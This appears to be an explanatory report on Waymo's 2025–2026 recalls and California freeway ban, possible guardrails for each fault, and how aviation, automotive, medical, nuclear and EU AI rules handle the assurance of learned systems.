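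California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The DMV cited three cars that entered a closure on US Route 101 on 5 November (Associated Press, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). These may not be the same three as in the recall filing, which dates its last incidents to 9 November. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The California ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*).

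Waymo says that none of the 11 incidents in October and November caused a collision or an injury, but 11 incidents are too few to show that driving into a closed lane is low-risk. By the same calculation as for failure-free hours, the record is consistent with a collision in up to 24% of such incidents. Incidents without injuries also don't add to Waymo's count of injury crashes, so a regulator relying on that count would not see the problem until a car had injured someone, such as a road worker.

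### Five recalls and their fixes

On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls that each covered 4,488 cars, apparently its whole driverless fleet. One concerned closed freeway lanes and the other concerned police hand signals. The table lists them with three earlier recalls.

| Recall | Cars | Fault | Status of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Moves off while the bus is still showing its stop signal | On all cars by 17 November 2025, but violations continued |
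| Floods, May 2026 | 3,791 | Slows for a flooded lane but doesn't stop | Restricted operation from 20 April; final fix pending at the time of filing |
| Freeway roadworks, June 2026 | 3,871 | Enters construction zones at speed | On all cars by 29 June, but more incidents from October |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | Enters closed lanes | No final fix by the end of November; no freeway driving |
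| Hand signals, November 2026 | 4,488 | Doesn't stay stopped for an officer | Update completed on 6 November |

The hand-signal recall followed a collision. According to Claims Journal, a Waymo car had obeyed an officer directing traffic, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 界面, reports that the regulator described the fault as a risk that the car might not remain stationary after first stopping for an officer's signal. Neither account reports a test of the update. A lack of complaints in its first few weeks would be weak evidence that it works, since most cars seldom meet an officer directing traffic.

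The school-bus fault has the clearest documented cause. American drivers must usually stop while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars did stop, but NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that they sometimes moved off again because their software classified them as blocking the bus. The fault began when a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other vehicles would do, which affected an existing feature for avoiding blocking buses.

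Neither part was obviously dangerous alone. Better predictions and making way for buses are both desirable, but together they sent cars past children getting off a bus. A team that tested only the component it had changed could easily have missed the fault. It also shows why a record of safe operation can lose much of its value after an update.

Waymo's first known case was on 22 September 2025, and the company decided on a fix on 30 October. By then, police or other authorities had begun issuing citations, and Waymo linked 12 of them to this fault. In November 2026, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the violations it had identified came after Waymo said the fix was in place. The later violations may have a different cause, which would make the original diagnosis incomplete rather than wrong.

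In the flood case, perception worked. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but kept going (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). Waymo's interim remedy was to keep its cars away from places and weather with a high flood risk. This is crude, but it is sensible because narrowing the operational design domain takes effect the same day and doesn't require engineers to understand the fault first.

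### Which guardrail could have caught each failure?

The filings describe what went wrong, but not what Waymo's validation layer did. Waymo says the layer checks compliance with traffic laws, and driving into a closed lane or past a stopped school bus would violate those laws. The layer may have lacked the relevant rule or the facts it needed, or it may have misjudged the situation. Knowing which happened would show whether Waymo needs a better checker or better information for it. The guardrails in this table are therefore inferred from the documented faults rather than identified by investigators.

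| Failure | Guardrail that might have caught it | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise car drags a pedestrian | Stay still after an impact until a person has checked | Cars block traffic after minor scrapes |
| Car moves off beside a school bus | Don't move while the stop arm is out | A broken stop arm could strand the car |
| Car stops obeying a hidden officer | Stay stopped until the officer clearly signals to go | Cars wait after the officer has left |
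| Car drives into floodwater | Don't enter water of unknown depth | Needless stops at shallow puddles |
| Car enters a planned freeway closure | Map of planned closures | Somebody must keep the map up to date |
| Car drives between cones | Treat a row of cones as a solid wall | Cars refuse some lanes that are open |
| Cars wait for help in a power cut | Follow the four-way-stop rule without asking | Nobody checks an unusual junction |

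In the first three cases, the car stopped correctly and then moved again for a bad reason. A car can stop on a single sign of danger, but it should stay stopped until it has evidence that the danger has passed. Losing sight of an officer isn't such evidence. The pendulum monitor built by Nesti and colleagues similarly gave control back to the neural network only after the rod had returned well inside its safe region. A hard interlock could do the same for a stopped car by recording the reason for the stop and releasing the brakes only when a matching condition was met, such as a school bus's stop arm folding away.

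The power cut shows a drawback of such interlocks. Each one adds a situation in which the car must stay stopped, and a car that has been stopped too long requests a remote assistant's permission to leave. If the assistants are busy, a rule that protects one pedestrian could help block a street to ambulances. An operator that adds these rules therefore also has to add staff or find safe ways for cars to move again without permission.

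Closed lanes are a different problem because the car never stops. A purely geometric checker would have let the cars through the gaps between the cones. A map can cover planned closures, and Waymo's first response in April took roughly this approach, but when a contractor starts work early, the car has to detect the cones and treat them as a boundary. Engineers could write and test a rule that joins detected cones into a wall. The rule would fail if the perception model missed several cones in a row, and it is unclear from the filing whether this happened in May.

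A remote assistant would probably respond too late to keep the car out of the roadworks. At 30 metres per second, a car covers 300 metres in the ten seconds it might take someone to look at the camera images and answer. By then the car would already be among the workers, though the assistant could still guide it out, which is the job Waymo expanded after May.

Another possible guardrail is an alert to the whole fleet. Five cars entered construction zones in Phoenix on one day, and seven in the Bay Area on another. All of them had the same type of driving software, so one car's mistake was a strong sign that the next would repeat it. When the first car ends up among cones, or a police officer stops it, the operator could close that stretch of road to every other car within seconds. A human driver who enters roadworks by mistake can't warn the drivers who follow. The alert wouldn't help the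 first car, and nobody outside Waymo can tell how many of the others it would have stopped, because the filings don't give the times and places of the individual entries.

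## What do regulators and standards require?

Waymo filed its recalls under a US law that requires companies to report safety defects once they find them. Newer rules for cars, aircraft and medical devices also require evidence before a learned system goes into service. Traceable code can't provide that evidence. In a September paper for aviation regulators in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) explains that a learned system's performance depends heavily on its data, and that a chain of requirements may not fully describe its behaviour.

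### A safety case with more kinds of evidence

For conventional software, a safety case can rest mostly on requirements, code and test results. For a learned component, regulators want evidence from the system's whole life. If the claim is that the car won't hit a stationary vehicle in its lane, the argument might have four parts:

- The training data suit the job. The evidence is a record of where the images came from, who labelled them and how many show trucks at dusk or overturned trailers.
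- The car drives only where its safeguards work. The evidence is a stated operational design domain, such as clear weather and speeds up to 64 km/h, and a mechanism that enforces it.
- Something catches the network's misses. The evidence is the analysis and testing of the lidar check.
- The company will find out if any of this is wrong. The evidence is a process for collecting near misses from cars in service, investigating them and changing the system.

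An assessor can check a coverage target against a number, but needs judgement to decide whether these four parts amount to "safe enough". Most disputes about safety cases are over who should make that judgement.

| Sector | What older rules ask | What regulators add for learned models | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, EU | Requirements traced to code and tests | Data controls, stated operating limits, monitoring in service | Draft, but EASA can impose parts of it on individual projects |
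| Cars, where regulators approve models before sale | Analysis of malfunctions, fixed tests | Audited safety management, safety case, reports from service | UN regulation adopted but not yet in force |
| Cars, US | Specific, objective tests that makers certify themselves | The same UN approach as a template; crash reports | Template voluntary, crash reports binding |
| Medical devices, US | A new application for each significant change | Advance approval of stated updates | Optional, but binding on a company that uses it |
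| Industrial machinery and plant | A safety integrity level for each safety function | Classes of AI and of the uses made of it | Mostly guidance |
| Nuclear plants | Several independent layers of protection | Principles for limiting the effects of AI failures | Guidance |
| High-risk AI, EU | Depends on the product | Risk management, data controls, logs, human oversight | Law, with most high-risk duties postponed |

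### Aviation's drafts

In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment that contains general specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. A second proposal will link these specifications to existing aviation rules, so they are not yet binding.

EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that under the proposal it would at first limit how critical an AI system's function may be, and would not allow systems to learn during operation. The ban on learning preserves much of the value of testing because the model in use is the same one the team tested. Developers would have to retrain a model offline and introduce each new version through a documented change process. Companies would also have to define performance indicators and monitor for deviations in service.

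EASA's technical guidance is ahead of its rules. Proposed Issue 03 of its Concept Paper, open for comment until 12 August 2026, extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and rule-based AI. It also covers what EASA calls Level 3, or advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. Level 1 AI assists a person, and Level 2 AI acts under a person's oversight. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flying school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals for Level 2 before 2035, or before 2050 for systems whose decisions people cannot override.

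The concept papers aren't law, but EASA already applies the first two to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a design that existing rules don't cover. The same guidance can therefore be binding for some manufacturers but not others.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter requirements. It told Halldale that black-box systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses and that AI should meet the same standards as any other aircraft system. Taken literally, this would exclude a camera network even when a verified controller could override it. EASA instead asks for a level of explanation that fits the use, and it acknowledges in its September paper that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough".

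The aviation industry is writing its own process standard for learned components, which SAE International calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. When the draft went out for consultation in August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. They also planned to produce supporting guidance and a study of reinforcement learning by mid-2027. Until regulators accept such a standard, each applicant has to negotiate separately what evidence to provide. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US report on work done up to 2024, describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify these systems with confidence.

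### How much credit does a monitor earn?

A manufacturer that puts a verified monitor around a network may need less evidence for the network itself. Engineers call this reduction assurance credit. ASTM's practice F3269, which describes runtime assurance for aircraft, is based on the idea that safety depends on the monitor, the switch and the backup, so the complex function they guard can have a lower assurance level. The practice is voluntary, and a manufacturer needs the regulator's agreement to rely on it.

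Figures from two older standards show how large the credit can be when a model and a monitor must both fail before anyone gets hurt. The standards are ARP4754B, the aviation industry's guidelines for developing aircraft systems, and ISO 26262, which covers cars.

| Level the hazard calls for | Monitor | Lowest level for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation, level A | A | C |
| Cars, ASIL D | D | QM, ordinary quality management |

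In both rows, the monitor itself must meet the full level. Both standards also require the two parts to be independent, so a monitor that reads the camera network's object list would receive little or no credit for catching that network's misses.

The credit helps a carmaker more than an aircraft manufacturer. A model in a car that is rated QM is exempt from the special requirements of ISO 26262, but the carmaker must still address the hazards of a model that works as designed and gives a wrong answer. An aircraft model at level C still faces most of the level A objectives, including some that a neural network can't meet in the usual way. But EASA's current guidance excludes learned components from levels A and B, so a monitor that lowers a model to level C could make the design one that EASA will consider.

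Credit also covers only what the monitor checks. A braking monitor reduces the evidence needed about missed trucks, but not about misread "Road closed" signs. EASA applies similar logic to AI tools that aviation companies use. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it does if people rely on the output unchecked. Few monitors in a moving car or aircraft verify everything the model produces.

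Meeting a lower assurance level doesn't show that a system fails rarely enough. If the target is one failure in a billion hours, a network and monitor that together miss a truck once in a million hours fail a thousand times too often.

### Voluntary standards for cars

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, but a camera-based perception network dazzled by low sun may be working as designed. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards of this kind. It calls circumstances such as low sun "triggering conditions" and has engineers classify driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. Engineers address known hazards by redesigning the system or restricting where it drives. They look for unknown hazards through varied simulation and road testing, then must argue that any they haven't found are acceptably rare.

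ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the approach of both standards to AI components, with requirements for data, training, testing and monitoring after release. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is quicker to produce and more provisional than a full ISO standard.

UL 4600, written mainly by Philip Koopman, is a standard for safety cases. It lists topics that a case must address, from unusual road users to maintenance mistakes, and calls for an independent assessor. It doesn't set an acceptable crash rate or require a driving test. The lists are useful because leaving out a hazard that is hard to address is an easy way to make a safety case look convincing.

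### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted two closely matched sets of rules for cars that do all the driving in stated conditions. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) explains how they differ legally. UN Regulation 185 is for places where regulators approve a model before sale, such as the EU, Japan and South Korea, and those that apply it must recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 is a template that the US, China and Canada can write into their own law.

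UN Regulation 185, one of the new global rules for driverless vehicles, can enter into force in late January 2027 at the earliest, because the formal notice that the United Nations (2026) sent on 30 July gives countries six months to object. More than a fifth of them must object to block it. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an expected start date about a month away, which was too early for this regulation. The EU has had its own binding rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022.

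Under the new rules, a manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". The manufacturer also needs an audited safety management system (its process for finding and controlling risks) and a safety case backed by simulation, track tests and road tests. As in EASA's proposal, the driving software must not learn while the car is in use. Officials must be able to have the system disabled remotely, and it must stay off until they allow it back on.

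The draft's requirements for driving are broad. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes one, that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and notes that the text sets no quantitative performance limits. The definition of a road user is also unsettled. According to the meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments* (2026), an expert from the group Sentient Futures proposed in May that it include animals, and others asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. The negotiators postponed the question to a later meeting.

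#### Fallback duties

When the car can't continue, it must reach what the UN calls a mitigated risk condition. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes this as a full stop with the parking brake on. The rules don't prescribe how the car reaches this condition, so it might stop in its lane, pull onto the shoulder, leave the motorway or drive to the nearest parking space.

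That leaves engineers free to choose the least bad response, which is sensible because the right choice depends so much on the road. But the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian also ended up stopped at the side of the road. Under these rules, only the separate duties to avoid collisions and limit their severity protect against a fallback like that.

The fallback also depends on people outside the car. In October 2026, the UK proposed considering new requirements for how cars perform when expected remote support doesn't arrive. This problem left Waymo's cars waiting at junctions during the San Francisco power cut.

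#### Monitoring duties

Manufacturers must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. Sandhu and colleagues list collisions, cyberattacks, emergency manoeuvres and driving outside the operational design domain among the reportable events. Cars must also record safety data, and amendments proposed in May would require keeping images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after.

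A car's failure to reach a mitigated risk condition must also be reported. However, the engineering body SAE pointed out during drafting that the text doesn't require a report when a car stops in an unsafe place, because it never defines what an unsafe place is. If a car parked just beyond a blind bend and nothing hit it, the regulator might never hear of it. This is a serious gap, because a company can learn more from many badly chosen stopping places than from the one that eventually causes a crash.

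A wide operational design domain can also keep events from being reported. If a company states that its cars can handle roadworks, a car that drives between the cones is still within its domain, so the company wouldn't have to file a report on the grounds that the car had left it.

#### What the US requires

US vehicle standards have to be specific and objective, and manufacturers certify their own compliance. The US helped write the UN template, and countries that accept such a template should start their own rule-making or explain why they can't. Lawyers at Sidley think the US almost certainly won't copy the template's text into its regulations.

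The US regulator, NHTSA, is updating its voluntary guidance instead. It is taking comments until July 2027 on possible new chapters, including ones about safety cases, remote assistance and road works. It already requires companies to report certain crashes, and it can order recalls. American regulators therefore still act mostly after a car is on the road, as they did with Waymo. China told the UN group that its national rules would contain additional and more detailed provisions than the template.

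### Approving updates in advance

A learned model can improve every month, but each retraining can make earlier evidence about it invalid. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses this with predetermined change control plans, which Congress authorised in 2022. Normally a company must apply again before it makes a significant change to an approved device. With a plan, it gets approval for certain future changes when the device itself is approved.

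The plan has three parts. The first describes the changes, such as retraining a pneumonia detector on images from new scanners. The second is a protocol that sets out the data, the tests, the scores the new version must reach and how the company will release it. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how the changes might affect each other. The company can then release an update without asking the regulator again, but only if the update passes the tests and stays within the plan.

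This is stricter than Utah's prescription pilot, where the protocol sets no score that the AI must reach before doctors reduce their oversight. How much a required score protects patients depends on the size of the test. Suppose a plan requires a detector to find at least 92% of pneumonia cases in a set of 500. If retraining had cut the true rate to 91%, the new version would still pass about a quarter of the time. A company that tried several versions and released the first one to pass would be even more likely to release a bad update, so the protocol should also limit repeated attempts.

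Carmakers want similar freedom. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed adding an "AI management system" to the UN rules. Regulators would oversee how a company develops and changes its models, and would not have to approve each new version again. That would work for small improvements. But Waymo's school-bus fault came from a better prediction model interacting with an older feature, and an audit of the process might not have caught it. A plan for updating a car's models would need to include tests of the whole vehicle in scenarios that the update wasn't meant to affect.

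### Industry and nuclear power

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 barely covers AI. It recommends against using AI to correct faults at any safety integrity level above the lowest. A 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, is more useful. It classifies AI by whether existing safety methods can cover it fully, partly or not at all, and separately by what the AI does. A network that decides when to shut a valve needs far more evidence than one that optimises production while an independent safety system can shut down the plant. The committees have been turning this report into a technical specification with requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

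The nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the US published a joint paper of principles for AI in September 2024. Under these principles, the care needed depends on how much the AI decides by itself and how bad its failure would be. The paper doesn't create new requirements, so plants remain subject to their existing rules. Those rules already assume that any single layer of protection may fail, which makes it easier to find a limited role for an unverified model in a plant than in a car.

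### The EU AI Act

The AI Act applies across sectors. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and logs, design for human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. After release, they must monitor their systems and report serious incidents.

These duties were originally due to apply in August 2026 for AI used in listed areas, such as running critical infrastructure, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Cars and aircraft mostly stay under their own laws, which must take the Act's requirements into account. EASA's proposal is the first large result of that arrangement.

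### Are safety cases too easy to pass?

Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, accepts the UN's comparison with a careful human driver as a principle but argues that it is insufficient without objective criteria for measuring it. Without such criteria, two companies could choose different human drivers for the comparison and both claim to pass. Waymo's advantage over human drivers, for example, shrinks if the company has overestimated the human crash rate.

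The other main objection to safety cases is that the people who write them want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006, a fire destroyed a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because those involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. Nancy Leveson has argued that asking engineers to show that a system is safe encourages them to look for supporting evidence, and that they should try to show that it is unsafe instead.

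An outside assessor is the usual protection, but there may not be one where companies certify themselves. Consumer Reports warns that safety cases could then become "unreviewed self-attestations". Under the UN rules, regulators audit the manufacturer's analysis of scenarios, but they start from a document the manufacturer wrote.

Supporters of safety cases reply that fixed tests miss the hazards of an open world. A regulator could require every car to stop for a stationary truck 200 times on a track. If a car stopped every time, the regulator could be 95% confident that it misses that truck on that track less than 1.5% of the time. The test wouldn't show whether the car would stop for an overturned trailer, and a developer who knew the test could train the car to pass it. The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles similarly cite the systems' complexity as the reason tests need to be supplemented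 with the manufacturer's documentation.

The reply shows that tests aren't enough, but not that regulators should do without them. A car that can't detect a row of cones on a dry track in daylight shouldn't be on a motorway, however good its safety case. In a 2024 survey by Consumer Reports, 59% of American adults strongly supported a "vision test" for driverless cars. The UN template lets countries add stricter requirements, so they could require a minimum test of this kind.

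A safety case can also include numerical limits. UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators, which attach a measurement and a limit to a claim. If the measurement crosses the limit, the claim is false and the company has to revise the case. Suppose Waymo had claimed in June 2026 that its cars no longer entered closed freeway lanes, and had set a limit of two entries a month. Its cars entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, so they would have exceeded the limit before California stepped in on 11 November. Waymo could not then have called these entries an acceptable residual risk, because it would already have defined what was acceptable in June.

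Good safety indicators give warning before anyone gets hurt. The European Commission presented the UN group with research on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a large study of American drivers. Distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.88, and time to collision did so with an AUROC of 0.83. These results come from human drivers, so someone still has to check whether the same measures predict crashes by automated vehicles. Neither measure would detect a car driving smoothly into an empty closed lane.

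Indicators such as crash counts also need to be measured against how much a system is used. Consumer Reports wants companies to report the miles their systems drive as well as their crashes. It also wants them to report whether the car had left its operational design domain, attempted a fallback or used remote assistance. Those details are more useful than the crash count for working out which guardrails work.

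Regulators need a way to check each requirement. In September 2026, the UK listed requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment provision, and some assessment provisions that match no requirement. Japan has asked the UN working group to consider specific rules for end-to-end driving models, because their decisions are hard to interpret and hard to reproduce after a crash. The group plans to address such questions between 2026 and 2028, by which time some countries may already have approved cars under the current text.
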